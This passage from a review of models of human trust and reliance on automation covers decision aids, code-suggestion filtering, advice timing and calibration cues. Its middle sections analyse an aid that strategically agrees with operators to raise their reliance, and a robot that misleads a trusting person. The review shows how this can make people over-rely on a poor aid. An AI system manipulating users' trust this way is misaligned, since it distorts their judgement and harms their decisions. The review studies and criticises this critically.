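The automation in this experiment never made a mistake, so the model describes how roadworks affect trust but not how drivers would respond to a failure. It also assumes that trust, risk and workload change in the same way whether the automation is on or off. It therefore leaves out how drivers learn about a system by using it, and how that learning affects their later use.

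### New people and new tasks

These models predict different things, so their scores can't show which is best.

| Model | What leads to reliance | What it predicts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and Lee | Trust minus self-confidence crosses a threshold | How many operators use automation for a given share of a trial | 24 people, with some parameters chosen to fit their data |
| Williams and colleagues | One of four combinations of trust and self-confidence | Whether a player turns on the assistant | 340 people, with a limited check on held-out data |
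| Li and colleagues | One of three trust levels, plus the latest result | Whether the final answer matches the AI's | 245 people, tested on those left out of the fitting |
| Tejeda and colleagues | The person's confidence, the AI's confidence and its accuracy | Switching when there is no recorded initial choice | 60 people, tested on held-out trials and compared with 75 others |
| Lebiere and colleagues | Remembered results of similar cases | Choice of helper and perceived reliability | 16 people, whose data helped to build the model |
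| Jeevanandam and Jain | Trust, perceived risk or workload crosses its own threshold | Whether a driver has the automation on | 16 people, each tested on the drive used for fitting |

Li and colleagues provide the best evidence on predicting new people's decisions, because they tested their model on participants it had not been trained on. The model could use each participant's earlier decisions and results to predict the next decision, but for the first it had only the participant's background and the profile they were shown. A system working with a new operator would start with the same limited information, and its predictions would be worst at the start.

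A system could start with a model of a typical person and adjust it as evidence comes in. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) presents separate models for each of 51 people supervising a robot, for three clusters of similar people and for the whole group. It describes 59% of participants as "ambivalent" about performance, 33% as pessimistic and 8% as optimistic, which suggests that a single model for everyone would misjudge a sizeable minority. With the group and cluster models, a system can predict a newcomer's trust in real time, but it would need a further rule to predict what that person does.

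Nobody tested any of the six models in the table on a second task without refitting it. Williams and colleagues limit their conclusions to their own game. Li and colleagues warn that their model may not work when people get no immediate feedback or the task requires specialist knowledge. Gao and Lee ask for data from a wider range of tasks and acknowledge that a single number may not capture a complex system's capability.

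Model parameters are difficult to transfer between tasks because their meaning depends on the task. Gao and Lee's threshold of 0.27 is a difference on a scale of capability that they defined by the size of faults in a pasteurisation plant. A search coordinator has no such scale, and a time step could be a minute, a suggestion or a whole search. New values would therefore have to be estimated from the coordinator's own reliance. Eight minutes of driving, recorded every second, gives a modeller 480 observations of whether the automation was on, though most repeat the previous one. A rescue team that receives five suggestions in a week, and already agrees with three of them, gives the modeller only two observations that can show whether the team relied on the agent.

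## What happens when a model includes agreement and the aid acts on it?

None of the six reliance models compared above includes agreement, although experiments suggest that agreement can change how people judge an aid. Heintzman and Williams added it to Gao and Lee's model and designed a decision aid that uses the extended model. If the aid predicts that the operator will follow its suggestion, it suggests the best option. Otherwise, it suggests the option it predicts the operator has already chosen, because in the model a match makes the operator more likely to rely on the aid later.

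### Adding agreement to perceived capability

After each suggestion, the modelled operator updates their belief about the aid's capability:

new belief = B + b₁(C − B) + A·b₂(1 − B)

Here B is the old belief and C is the aid's true capability. A is 1 if the suggestion matched the operator's initial choice and −1 if it did not. The parameter b₁ sets how quickly belief approaches the truth, and b₂ sets the strength of the agreement effect. The operator's preference for the aid then follows the belief:

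new preference = (1 − s) × old preference + s × new belief + noise

The operator relies on the aid whenever the preference is at or above the reliance threshold, θ.

Suppose an operator believes an aid's capability is 0.6 when it is really 0.7, and b₁ and b₂ are both 0.03. Information about the aid's performance raises the belief by 0.003. A match adds another 0.012, bringing the belief to 0.615, while a mismatch subtracts 0.012, leaving it at 0.591. A mismatch can therefore move the belief away from the truth, even though Heintzman and Williams assume the operator always has access to the aid's true capability, for example on a display.

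Unlike Gao and Lee's model, this one leaves out self-confidence and compares a single preference with a fixed threshold. If we read the threshold as self-confidence, the operator is equally sure of every choice and doesn't become surer when the aid agrees. Participants in the rearrest experiment became more confident after the algorithm agreed with them, but their reliance on it did not detectably increase. In Gao and Lee's model, a match that raised trust and self-confidence equally would leave reliance unchanged, whereas in this model a match can only encourage reliance. A fixed threshold also can't reproduce the interaction between trust and self-confidence in the game that Williams and colleagues studied.

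Heintzman and Williams also dropped the second threshold. In their model, reliance starts and stops at the same value, so small fluctuations around that value can switch reliance on and off.

Heintzman and Williams call the parameter s "reliance inertia", which is misleading because a larger s gives more weight to the current belief and so means less inertia, as Gao and Lee state. Heintzman and Williams also link high values of s to slower growth in reliance, the opposite of what their equation implies. They write that a lower s makes operators switch more often. This could happen because noise accumulates when operators hold on to old preferences, but a lower s still slows their response to new evidence.

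Heintzman and Williams support the agreement effect by citing *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019), which is about a different problem. In its main example, a person and a robot are setting a table, and each would prefer the other to carry the plates. The robot can carry plates easily, but if it brings only one, a trusting person concludes that carrying is hard for it and brings two themselves. The robot's reward rises from 2.4 to 2.8, and the person's falls from 4 to 2. Nobody programmed the robot to mislead the person. It does so because misleading is the best plan against someone who takes its actions at face value.

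This example resembles what Heintzman and Williams's aid does. Their modelled operator takes a match as a sign of competence, but the aid may have produced the match only to make the operator rely on it. The example doesn't show that agreement makes people rely on a system. The speed-dating experiments are better evidence of this effect, at least when people receive no feedback, but they don't provide a value for b₂.

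### Where the belief settles

Heintzman and Williams don't calculate the long-run belief, but it follows from their equation. If the aid agrees with the operator in a share q of trials, the average value of A is

m = q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

The belief stops moving, on average, when the pull towards the truth and the effect of agreement cancel out:

b₁(C − B) + m·b₂(1 − B) = 0

Solving for B gives

long-run belief = (b₁C + m·b₂) ÷ (b₁ + m·b₂)

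This holds if b₁ + m·b₂ is positive and matches occur independently of the operator's current belief. The table shows the result when b₁ and b₂ are equal, for instance both 0.03.

| True capability | 30% agreement | 50% agreement | 70% agreement | 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

With a threshold of 0.6, an operator will rely on an aid with a capability of 0.7 if it agrees with them 90% of the time, but not if it agrees 30% of the time. The operator will also rely on an aid with a capability of only 0.4 if it agrees 90% of the time. This is over-reliance, because that aid's own best suggestions are mostly wrong. The operator would rate it above the more capable aid that agrees 30% of the time.

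In this model, a more accurate aid can reach a higher long-run belief than one that agrees with the operator more often. When b₁ and b₂ are equal, the independent aid from the earlier example (80% accuracy, 62% agreement) reaches 0.84, and the copying aid (63% accuracy, 83% agreement) reaches 0.78. The copying aid reaches the higher belief only if b₂ is at least about four times b₁.

The belief is accurate when the aid agrees exactly half the time, however many options there are. This makes little sense for a search with ten sectors. If the coordinator is right 60% of the time, the aid is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent and spread evenly, they will agree only 43% of the time. That is far more often than two random guesses would agree, yet it lowers the long-run belief from 0.70 to 0.65.

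Disagreement can also drive the belief below zero, which has no meaning because capability, C, is a probability in the simulation. If b₂ equals b₁, the belief in an aid that always disagrees falls by b₁(1 − C) at every step. With C = 0.7 and both parameters at 0.03, the belief falls by 0.009 per trial and drops from 0.7 to below zero in 78 trials. If b₂ is larger than b₁, the fall accelerates.

This happens because disagreement pushes the belief away from 1 instead of pulling it towards 0. One fix would be to replace the last term with b₂(1 − B) after a match and −b₂·B after a mismatch. The long-run belief would then be (b₁C + b₂q) ÷ (b₁ + b₂), which always lies between the aid's true capability, C, and its agreement rate, q. With b₁ = b₂ and C = 0.7, constant disagreement would lower the belief only to 0.35.

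### How the aid uses the model

The aid runs its own copy of the reliance model, which Heintzman and Williams call the indicator model, to predict whether the operator is currently relying on the aid. A separate predictor estimates the operator's initial choice. If the operator recorded that choice before the aid responded, as a search coordinator might, the aid wouldn't need to predict it and could agree every time.

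| | The operator is relying on the aid | The operator is not relying on the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid predicts reliance and suggests the best option | The operator takes the best option | The operator keeps the initial choice, and belief falls if the two differ |
| Aid predicts no reliance and suggests the predicted choice | The operator takes the predicted choice, which may not be the best | The operator keeps the initial choice, and belief usually rises |

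In the model, agreeing with an operator who isn't relying on the aid doesn't make the outcome worse, because that operator would have ignored the best option anyway. But a real coordinator who usually ignores the aid might still reconsider the wooded slope if the aid suggested the stream bed, especially if they were already unsure of the slope. If the aid suggests the slope instead, the coordinator loses that reason to reconsider.

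The long-run calculation shows how the strategy could work. Suppose the aid's capability is 0.6, the threshold is 0.7, and b₁ and b₂ are both 0.03. The operator chooses the best option unaided in 65% of trials, and the aid predicts the operator's choice correctly in 80%. If the aid always suggests the best option, it agrees with the operator 65% of the time and belief settles at 0.69, just too low for reliance. Belief would settle at 0.75, above the threshold, if the aid always suggested the choice it predicts.

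The adaptive aid alternates between trying to agree with the operator and suggesting the best option. Near the threshold, each trial in which it tries to agree raises belief by an average of 0.0024, and each trial in which it suggests the best option lowers belief by 0.0003. One attempt to agree therefore offsets eight suggestions of the best option. If the aid can always detect whether the operator is relying on it, and there is no noise or delay, the operator will rely on it in about eight trials out of nine and get the best option in 96% of trials instead of 65%.

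The same strategy does harm when the aid is poor. Suppose a coordinator chooses the right sector out of ten in 70% of cases, while the aid's best suggestion is right in only 40%. If the aid always offered its best suggestion, and its errors were independent of the coordinator's, the two would agree in 30% of cases. With equal parameters and a threshold of 0.6, belief would fall towards zero, and the coordinator would sensibly ignore the aid.

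If the aid matches the coordinator's choice 90% of the time when the coordinator isn't relying on it, belief climbs past 0.6 and the coordinator starts to follow the aid's own suggestions. Belief then falls about three times as fast as it rose, so the coordinator relies on the aid in about a quarter of cases. The coordinator's share of correct choices drops from 70% to 62.5%.

The poor aid gains this reliance because agreement raises reliance in the equation, whatever the quality of the aid's own suggestions. The model also misrepresents experience, because C is always the capability of the aid's best option, even in trials where the aid suggests something else. A coordinator who kept a record of the suggestions would see the aid's own advice mixed with copies of the coordinator's choices, and might learn little about how good the aid's advice is.

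### Real choices and simulated reliance

Heintzman and Williams tested the aid using choices that people had made between gambles. The data come from a competition described in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019), and contain 694,500 choices by 926 people. Each person played 30 games, and in each game chose between the same two gambles 25 times. They received no feedback on the first five choices. After each later choice, they saw what both gambles had paid out.

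Heintzman and Williams write that the participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. But Plonsky and colleagues write that the 480 participants in the two newest experiments took part at two Israeli universities, and that most were undergraduates. The earlier experiments drew on a similar pool.

In the search-and-rescue interpretation, each gamble stands for a way of searching. One might cover a lot of ground quickly but with a high risk of missing the lost person, while the other is slower and more thorough. The aid has room to improve people's choices because they often don't choose the option that the researchers' calculation favours.

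None of the 926 people received suggestions from an aid. Heintzman and Williams took each person's recorded choice as the initial choice and used the equations to decide whether a simulated operator would keep it or switch. They drew the operator's parameters at random from these ranges:

| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| b₁, the speed of learning about capability | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| b₂, the agreement effect | 0.01 to 0.05 |
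| s, the weight of the current belief | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| θ, the reliance threshold | 0.5 to 0.7 |

Because b₁ and b₂ have the same range, b₂ is larger for about half of the operators drawn this way, and constant disagreement would lower those operators' belief without limit. The operators also learn slowly. With b₁ at 0.03 and no agreement effect, belief takes 23 trials, nearly a whole game, to close half the gap to the truth. The weights that Gao and Lee chose to fit their data correspond to b₁ values of 0.5 and 0.1 here, though a time step doesn't mean the same thing in the two models.

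#### Predicting the initial choice

The choice predictor is a neural network that takes as input a description of the two gambles and the person's last five choices. It predicted the next choice correctly about 80% of the time on data it was not trained on (the paper gives 83% in one place and 80% in another). The researchers did not use the training data in the simulation.

With two options, random guessing would be right half of the time, but that is a weak standard. A predictor that assumed people would repeat their last choice might do better, but the paper doesn't report how accurate it would be. In the original competition, one track asked entrants to predict particular people's choices in games left out of the training data, and none of the 12 entries did better than assuming that each person would behave like the average participant. The neural network has an easier task because its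 input includes what the person has just done in the same game.

#### Updating the reliance model

The aid starts with an inaccurate copy of the operator's parameters and updates it after every ten games (250 trials). It uses approximate Bayesian computation, which simulates many operators with different parameters, compares their records with the observed one, and keeps the parameters whose records are similar enough. Each simulated person plays 30 games before the next one arrives, so only the first two updates are useful for that person. In some runs, predictions improved clearly after the first update and only slightly after the second.

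The comparison uses the mean, variance and skew of the records. For a record of zeros and ones, such as whether the operator relied on the aid in each trial, the mean determines the variance and skew. Applied to a whole record, these measures therefore compare only how often operators relied on the aid, not when. An operator who relied on it only in the first half would look the same as one who relied on it only in the second, although the two would need different suggestions.

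### How much reliance increased

Heintzman and Williams compared their adaptive aid with a "myopic" aid that always suggests the best option. Average reliance was higher with the adaptive aid in all 27 combinations of b₂, s and θ they tried, by between 3% and 28%. These percentages are relative, so a 28% increase would take reliance from, say, 50% to 64%.

| Reliance threshold | Smallest increase | Largest increase | Average of nine combinations |
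|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2% | 7.8% | 5.9% |
| 0.6 | 7.0% | 11.6% | 9.4% |
| 0.7 | 8.0% | 28.3% | 18.6% |

The increase was largest among operators with a high threshold, who are the most reluctant to rely on the aid. The long-run formula suggests why. The best option's capability is about 0.5 or more in every game, so if the operator also chooses that option at least half of the time, belief settles at 0.5 or above with either aid. An operator with a threshold of 0.5 will therefore come to rely on both, and the adaptive aid can do little except speed this up. With a threshold of 0.7, there are more games in which agreement determines whether the operator comes to rely on the aid.

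Other patterns are less clear. When θ was 0.7 and s was 0.1, the increase fell from 25% to 12.5% as the agreement effect grew stronger. When s was 0.5, it rose from 20% to 28%. The paper gives no margins of error for these figures, so some of the variation may be due to chance.

With the myopic aid, a stronger agreement effect tended to reduce reliance. Heintzman and Williams think this was probably because of errors in predicting the operator's choice, but the myopic aid doesn't use those predictions. In the long-run formula, a larger b₂ lowers belief when the aid agrees less than half the time. The aid could have agreed that rarely in games where people preferred the other gamble.

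### Would more reliance bring better results?

The aid's stated purpose is to increase the total reward from the operator's choices, but the paper reports only reliance and how well the aid predicted it. Higher reliance would raise the reward if the aid always detected it and suggested the best option. When the aid fails to detect reliance, it suggests the choice it predicts the operator will make and misses a chance to increase the reward.

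These misses can cancel out the gain. Suppose the best option is right 80% of the time, the operator is right 70% of the time, and the predicted choice is as good as the operator's own. If the operator relies on a myopic aid in half of the trials, they are right 75% of the time. If the adaptive aid raises reliance to 64% and never misses it, they are right only 76.4% of the time. If the aid misses 22% of the trials in which the operator relies on it, the benefit disappears.

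If reliance increases by a proportion g, the aid improves results only if it misses less than g ÷ (1 + g) of the operator's reliance. For the smallest increase in the simulation, 3.2%, that limit is about 3%. The paper's measure of prediction performance can't show whether the aid stayed below the limit, because it combines errors about reliance with errors about the operator's choice.

Dubois (2020), in *Partage de tâches adaptatif dans une équipe humain-machine* (adaptive task sharing in a human–machine team), designed a system that suggests how an operator and a machine should divide a series of classification tasks. It adapts its suggestions to the operator's workload and trust. In tests with simulated operators, the team's long-run reward was 24% higher on average than under a fixed strategy. The adaptive strategy kept its advantage despite some of the errors that Dubois introduced into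 the models of performance and trust. Dubois left experimental tests for later work.

Heintzman and Williams's choice of task also rules out over-reliance. They define the aid's capability as the probability that its recommended gamble will pay more in total than the other over the rest of the game. If this falls below 0.5, the aid recommends the other gamble. By this definition, the aid never recommends the less promising gamble, so more reliance on it always counts as an improvement. Their simulation could not include an aid of capability 0.4, like the one that harmed the search coordinator.

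Even with this definition, the aid doesn't always recommend the gamble with the higher average reward. Suppose one gamble always pays 1, and the other has a 10% chance of paying 20 and otherwise pays nothing. The second is worth 2 on average. With 24 trials left, it has a 71% chance of paying more in total, so the aid recommends it. With six left, the chance is only 47%, so the aid switches to the sure payment, which is worth half as much. The researchers' formula also describes each gamble by one high and one low payoff, although some gambles in the data had as many as ten possible payoffs, and participants weren't told the probabilities for some gambles.

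### What a real aid would not know

After every trial, the simulated aid learns from a record of whether the operator was relying on it, even if its suggestion matched the operator's initial choice. A real aid could not observe reliance when the two matched, because the operator's final choice would be the same either way.

The strategy makes this worse by aiming for agreement. If an operator ignores the aid for 250 trials and the aid predicts 80% of their choices correctly, only 50 trials will show that they are ignoring it. The operator did something unexpected in those trials, so they may not be typical. A search team that handles five suggestions a week would take almost a year to complete the 250 trials.

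The aid also has the advantage of using the same equations as the simulated operators. Its starting parameters are inaccurate, but they are derived from those of the operator it will work with. An aid working with an unfamiliar coordinator would have no such starting point, and the coordinator might not follow the equations at all. The simulation therefore shows that the aid can increase reliance in people who behave as the model assumes, but it provides no evidence that real operators do.

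Even the initial choices are less realistic than they look, because they were recorded without any advice. They stay the same if the aid suggests the second gamble ten times in a row. A real operator might start making different initial choices after a few suggestions, or make them less carefully.

The simulation also assumes that operators can see the aid's true capability and that agreement still affects their opinion of the aid. Agreement seems to matter less under those conditions, since it had little or no effect of its own on reliance in the speed-dating and dot tasks when participants received feedback. If agreement has little effect on operators who know how capable the aid is, the adaptive strategy would gain little from using agreement.

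### Inflating capability and lowering reliance

Heintzman and Williams note that overstating the aid's capability to the operator could increase reliance in the model, but they reject this because it would undermine the goal of appropriate reliance. Deliberate agreement can have much the same effect. With b₁ and b₂ equal, an aid with a capability of 0.7 that agrees 90% of the time has a perceived capability of 0.83. A display that falsely reported 0.83 would produce the same belief in an operator who was unaffected by agreement. The operator overestimates the aid in both cases, whether or not agreement is ethically better than a false figure.

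They also say an aid should not always try to match the operator's choice. If an operator is using the aid unsafely, it may be better to reduce the operator's reliance on it. Heintzman and Williams say their formulation allows this, but they leave it to future work because their data are limited and the idea needs to be tested with people.

The aid would have difficulty lowering reliance through its suggestions alone. In the model, it would have to disagree with the operator more often, but an operator who relies on it will act on whatever it suggests. If a coordinator has already chosen the best sector, the aid can disagree only by suggesting a worse one, and the coordinator will then send the team there. To avoid this, the aid would need another way to reduce the coordinator's reliance, such as a warning that its suggestions are less accurate in forest.

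## When should a system change, withhold or annotate its suggestions, and does it help?

A decision aid doesn't have to present every suggestion in the same way. It can withhold a suggestion, delay it, change it, or add a warning or an explanation. An intervention like this improves a decision only if it changes what the operator does, and it may cost time or attention. For a single decision, the net benefit is

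benefit = (r₁ − r₀) × G − c

Here r₁ and r₀ are the probabilities that the operator relies on the aid with and without the intervention. G is the expected gain from relying on the aid instead of keeping the initial choice, and c is the loss from interrupting. The system should intervene if the benefit is positive.

Suppose a search aid correctly places a lost person near a stream bed, but the coordinator has chosen to search a wooded slope. Switching would save 20 minutes of searching. Considering the suggestion would take the coordinator away from the radio and delay the search by 2 minutes. If the coordinator has only a 5% chance of switching, showing the suggestion saves an average of 0.05 × 20 = 1 minute, which is less than the 2-minute delay. The aid should therefore withhold the suggestion, even though it is correct. Showing it is worthwhile only if the chance of a switch is above 10%.

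A suggestion can do harm even if it takes no time or effort to read, because G is negative when the operator is more likely than the aid to be right. The aid should then withhold the suggestion or make the operator less likely to follow it.

The formula assumes that the operator is equally likely to follow right and wrong suggestions, so it undervalues suggestions to an operator who can tell right ones from wrong ones. It also ignores a suggestion's effects on later decisions, which Heintzman and Williams's aid is meant to influence by agreeing with the operator.

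### Withholding suggestions

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, apply this reasoning to GitHub Copilot, which suggests code when a programmer pauses. They measure the benefit in time. A suggestion takes time to check, and sometimes to wait for, and it saves time only if the programmer accepts it. It is therefore worth showing only if the chance of acceptance is at least

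(checking time + waiting time) ÷ (writing time after a rejection − editing time after an acceptance)

If checking takes 4 seconds, writing 30 and editing 10, with no waiting, this threshold is 20%.

The researchers' best model explained only 13% of the variation in checking time, so they predicted acceptance alone and hid suggestions that programmers would probably reject. If the code written so far is enough to predict a rejection, their system saves computing time by not generating a suggestion. Otherwise, it generates one and uses a second model to decide whether to show it.

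Mozannar and colleagues tested the method on the records of 535 programmers at Microsoft, who had seen 168,807 suggestions and accepted about a fifth of them. At a cautious setting, the system would have hidden 25% of suggestions, and programmers had rejected 95% of those. At a more aggressive setting, it would have hidden 53%, and programmers had rejected 91% of those.

The aggressive setting would have raised the acceptance rate from 22.5% to about 38%, not doubled it to 45.6% as the paper calculates. Out of 1,000 suggestions, programmers would accept 225. The system would hide 529 suggestions, including about 46 of those 225, or a fifth. That leaves 179 acceptances among the 471 suggestions shown.

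A higher acceptance rate doesn't show that programmers finish sooner. Hiding suggestions that would be rejected raises the rate even if rejecting them would have taken almost no time, and a rejected suggestion may still have given someone an idea. Mozannar and colleagues acknowledge that rejected suggestions may be valuable and that a user study is needed. Their method could also serve careless programmers badly. If someone accepts nearly everything, the model will predict that they will accept the next suggestion too, and the system will show it even if the code is bad.

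Usage records also leave out much of what determines acceptance. In a smaller dataset, 21 programmers had labelled what they were doing at each moment, such as thinking about their code or looking at documentation. A model correctly predicted whether they would accept a suggestion 62% of the time without these labels and 84% with them.

Using predicted acceptance to choose between suggestions can also favor very short ones. The researchers took correct solutions to 164 programming problems, cut each one off at every possible point, and had a model pick the fragment it predicted programmers were most likely to accept. When the model could already see the first lines of the solution, the fragment it picked ended within the first fifth of the remaining text for more than 60 problems. For at least 40, the fragment was a single word or symbol. A short fragment is less likely to contain a mistake,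 but it saves the programmer less work.

#### Advising people who are probably wrong

In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) tried to improve accuracy instead of acceptance. Each of 1,096 online participants assessed 50 criminal defendants, estimating the risk that each would break the terms of their pretrial release. An algorithm estimated the same risk. The researchers trained a model on 6,250 earlier human estimates to predict when the algorithm's estimate would be closer to the outcome than the person's. In the experiment, participants gave their own estimate first, and the model used it to determine whether to show them the algorithm's.

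The score in the table is 1 minus the squared error, averaged over all estimates. The last column covers cases where the algorithm's estimate appeared and differed from the participant's.

| When participants saw the algorithm's estimate | Average score | Share who adopted it exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – |
| In randomly chosen cases | 0.755 | 68% |
| Always, after their own estimate | 0.770 | 31% |
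| When the trained model recommended it | 0.781 | 74% |
| Only when it was in fact closer to the outcome | 0.825 | 72% |

The trained model showed advice in 37% of cases and made the right decision about showing it 74% of the time. Participants who received this selective advice scored significantly higher than those who always received advice, but the gain was small. The selective-advice group scored about 0.78, and the algorithm alone scored about 0.80. About a third of the defendants broke their release terms, so someone who gave every defendant a 30% risk would also have scored about 0.78.

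Noti and Chen also report that this group outperformed the algorithm on a second score, 1 minus the absolute error. But this score rewards extreme answers. Estimating zero risk for everyone would have scored about 0.67, higher than any group did.

Selective advice also changed the kind of mistakes people made. If an estimate above 30% counts as high risk, participants wrongly rated 23% of the defendants who kept to their terms as high risk, compared with 38% under constant advice. But they missed 51% of those who broke their terms, compared with 42%. These rates imply a d′ of roughly 0.7 with selective advice and 0.5 with constant advice, so people distinguished the two kinds of defendant somewhat better. They also leaned more towards rating defendants as low risk, which a court might not want.

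People followed advice more readily when they saw it less often. Among participants who received advice at random, those who received less of it were more likely to adopt it (a correlation of −0.23). Noti and Chen call this a scarcity effect. It can make well-chosen advice more useful, but it also applies to badly chosen advice. The group with randomly timed advice adopted it more than twice as often as the group with constant advice, but scored lower.

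The experiment doesn't show whether people take the absence of advice as approval of their first choice, because participants could not change their estimate when they received no advice.

### Warning operators who rely at the wrong time

An aid can also keep making suggestions but add a calibration cue, a message or signal meant to match reliance to the system's true capability. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) tested cues in a simulated drone flight. At each checkpoint on a road, participants either let the drone look for potholes automatically or examined a photograph themselves. After six checkpoints, a storm reduced the accuracy of automatic inspection from 90% to 50%. Participants who inspected the photographs themselves during the storm were right more than 80% of the time. A display showed the current reliability of automatic inspection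 throughout.

The system inferred over-reliance from behaviour. It flagged a checkpoint if the participant chose automatic inspection when manual inspection was more accurate. If it had also flagged at least one of the previous two checkpoints, it gave a cue just after the participant made the choice. One group received no cues, and the other four each received a different kind.

| Cue | Manual inspection, good weather | Manual inspection, storm | Accuracy, storm |
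|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning sign | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Text: "This choice might not be a good idea" | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Cartoon drone with expressive eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |

Without a cue, participants hardly changed their behaviour in the storm, even though the display showed the drop in reliability. The written warning had the largest effect, and only the group that received it inspected manually significantly more often in the storm than the group without cues. This group also distinguished potholes from undamaged road better, with a d′ of 0.92 against 0.38, but the differences in accuracy between the five groups were not statistically significant. We would expect a gain of about this size from the extra manual inspections, so the experiment may have been too small to confirm it.

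The results cover 116 of the 194 participants, because the other 78 flew off the route and ran out of time. The experiment didn't compare adaptive cues with the same warning given either once when the storm began or at random times. It therefore shows that a clear warning can change behaviour, but not that the system needs to detect over-reliance in each person.

In a second experiment, *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) used the written warning for both over-reliance and under-reliance. Seventy participants completed three stretches of eight checkpoints in alternating weather. During a storm between two spells of good weather, participants who received the warning inspected manually at 50% of checkpoints, compared with 28% for those who did not. In good weather between two storms, when the drone was more accurate, the figures were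 22% and 32%. The researchers conclude that the warning helps with both problems, but the evidence on under-reliance is weak because a 10-percentage-point gap between groups of 14 and 21 people could easily be due to chance.

In both experiments, the system could issue correct warnings because the researchers had already established that people did better than the drone in storms and worse in good weather. A real aid would have to estimate the operator's accuracy as well as its own. If it overestimated the operator's accuracy, it would discourage the operator from using automation they needed.

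*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) reports a test of a similar method, in which participants managed missions for uninhabited vehicles by agreeing or disagreeing with automated advice. When their trust was inappropriate, some received a message telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. The message did not help participants use the advice more accurately. A display that revealed more about the automation did, and it also sped up decisions and reduced perceived workload.

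These results conflict less than they seem to, since the drone experiment with four kinds of cue found no significant gain in accuracy either. The wording may also matter. When there are only two options, "This choice might not be a good idea" points to the other one, whereas an operator told to check carefully still has to find out what is wrong.

#### Predicting whether a cue will help

The drone system reacted only after it had observed a pattern of over-reliance. Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, instead try to predict a cue's effect before giving it. Their Predictive Reliance Calibrator is designed for a task in which people read distorted characters in 60 images. For each image, the person decides whether to type the answer or leave it to an AI, without first seeing the AI's answer. The cue is the AI's confidence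 in its answer.

A neural network trained on data from 151 people predicts how likely the person is to leave the image to the AI, with and without the cue. The system compares both predictions with the estimated chance that the AI will read the image correctly. In one case, that chance was 85%, and predicted reliance was 35% without the cue and 66% with it. The cue would narrow the gap from 50 percentage points to about 20, so the system gave it, and the participant correctly chose the AI. A threshold sets how much a cue must narrow the gap before the system gives it, which determines how often cues appear.

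Fukuchi and Yamada tested the calibrator on 52 new participants and compared them with people from the training data, who had received cues at random. With random cues, people chose less well between the AI and themselves as cues became rarer, but with the calibrator the number of cues made little difference. Many participants had worked out that the AI did well on certain kinds of image, such as those with a blue background, so they presumably didn't need a cue for each such image.

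The calibrator can fail when its model mispredicts whether a person will rely on the AI. One participant left three images to the AI, saw it get all three wrong, and typed the fourth answer themselves. For the fifth image, the model still predicted a 96% chance that the participant would choose the AI, with or without a cue, so the calibrator gave no cue. The participant typed the answer, although the AI would have been right. Fukuchi and Yamada suspect that the model had learned to associate blue backgrounds with reliance and gave too little weight to the participant's recent experience with the AI.

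The calibrator's target is also flawed because it sets ideal reliance equal to the AI's chance of success, which amounts to the probability matching described earlier. Suppose a person would read an image correctly 84% of the time and the AI 70%. The person should always read it alone, but the calibrator's target is for them to choose the AI 70% of the time, which would lower their accuracy to 74%. This probably did little harm in the experiment, where the AI's estimated chance of success was mostly close to 0% or 100%. Fukuchi and Yamada acknowledge that their method ignores human ability and say that it should compare that ability with the AI's.

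### Responding to the operator's trust

Some systems adapt to how much the user trusts them. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, had people make 30 decisions with a simulated AI and rate their trust in it after each one. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from their symptoms. Participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, made a final choice, and then learned the correct answer.

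Before any intervention was tested, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. The AI's stated confidence accurately indicated how often it was right. Working alone, the doctors were right 74% of the time. They would have been right about 79% of the time if they had ignored their general trust in the AI and followed it only when its stated confidence was above 74%.

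The researchers then had the AI add an argument for its answer when trust was low and an argument against it when trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%. Forcing people to pause reduced over-reliance but not under-reliance. A pause may help a trusting person notice a mistake, but it gives a sceptical person no new reason to accept the advice. The researchers report similar benefits from adapting to trust when a real language model provided the help.

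This method requires a measure of the operator's trust. Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to infer trust from participants' interactions with the AI, but none of their methods identified moments of low and high trust accurately enough. A working system would therefore need repeated ratings from the operator, and a search coordinator is unlikely to rate their trust in the aid after every suggestion.

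An aid might do better by adapting to how each person has relied on it so far. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) reports that each person's rate of over-reliance was stable throughout the study. This is compatible with trust varying from one decision to the next, because some people may over-rely more than others at every level of trust. Personality questionnaires hardly predicted a person's rate, so a designer could not reliably identify over-reliant people in advance. The paper suggests adjusting the assistance while observing each person. But the aid can recognise over-reliance only if it has data on which of its suggestions were wrong.

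#### Planning a robot's actions around trust

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, describe a robot that changes the order of its actions. The robot clears three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. For each object, a person can let the robot pick it up or step in and pick it up themselves. The team earns the most when the robot clears the glass, loses the most when the robot breaks it, and earns nothing when the person steps in.

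The robot can't observe a person's trust, so it keeps a probability for each of seven trust levels and updates these probabilities when the person steps in or lets it continue. A model based on data from 222 people predicts how each success, failure or intervention changes trust, and how trust affects the next intervention. The planner picks the actions with the highest expected total reward. The robot begins with the plastic bottles because people rarely step in when it reaches for one. By the time it reaches for the glass, people have seen it succeed several times.

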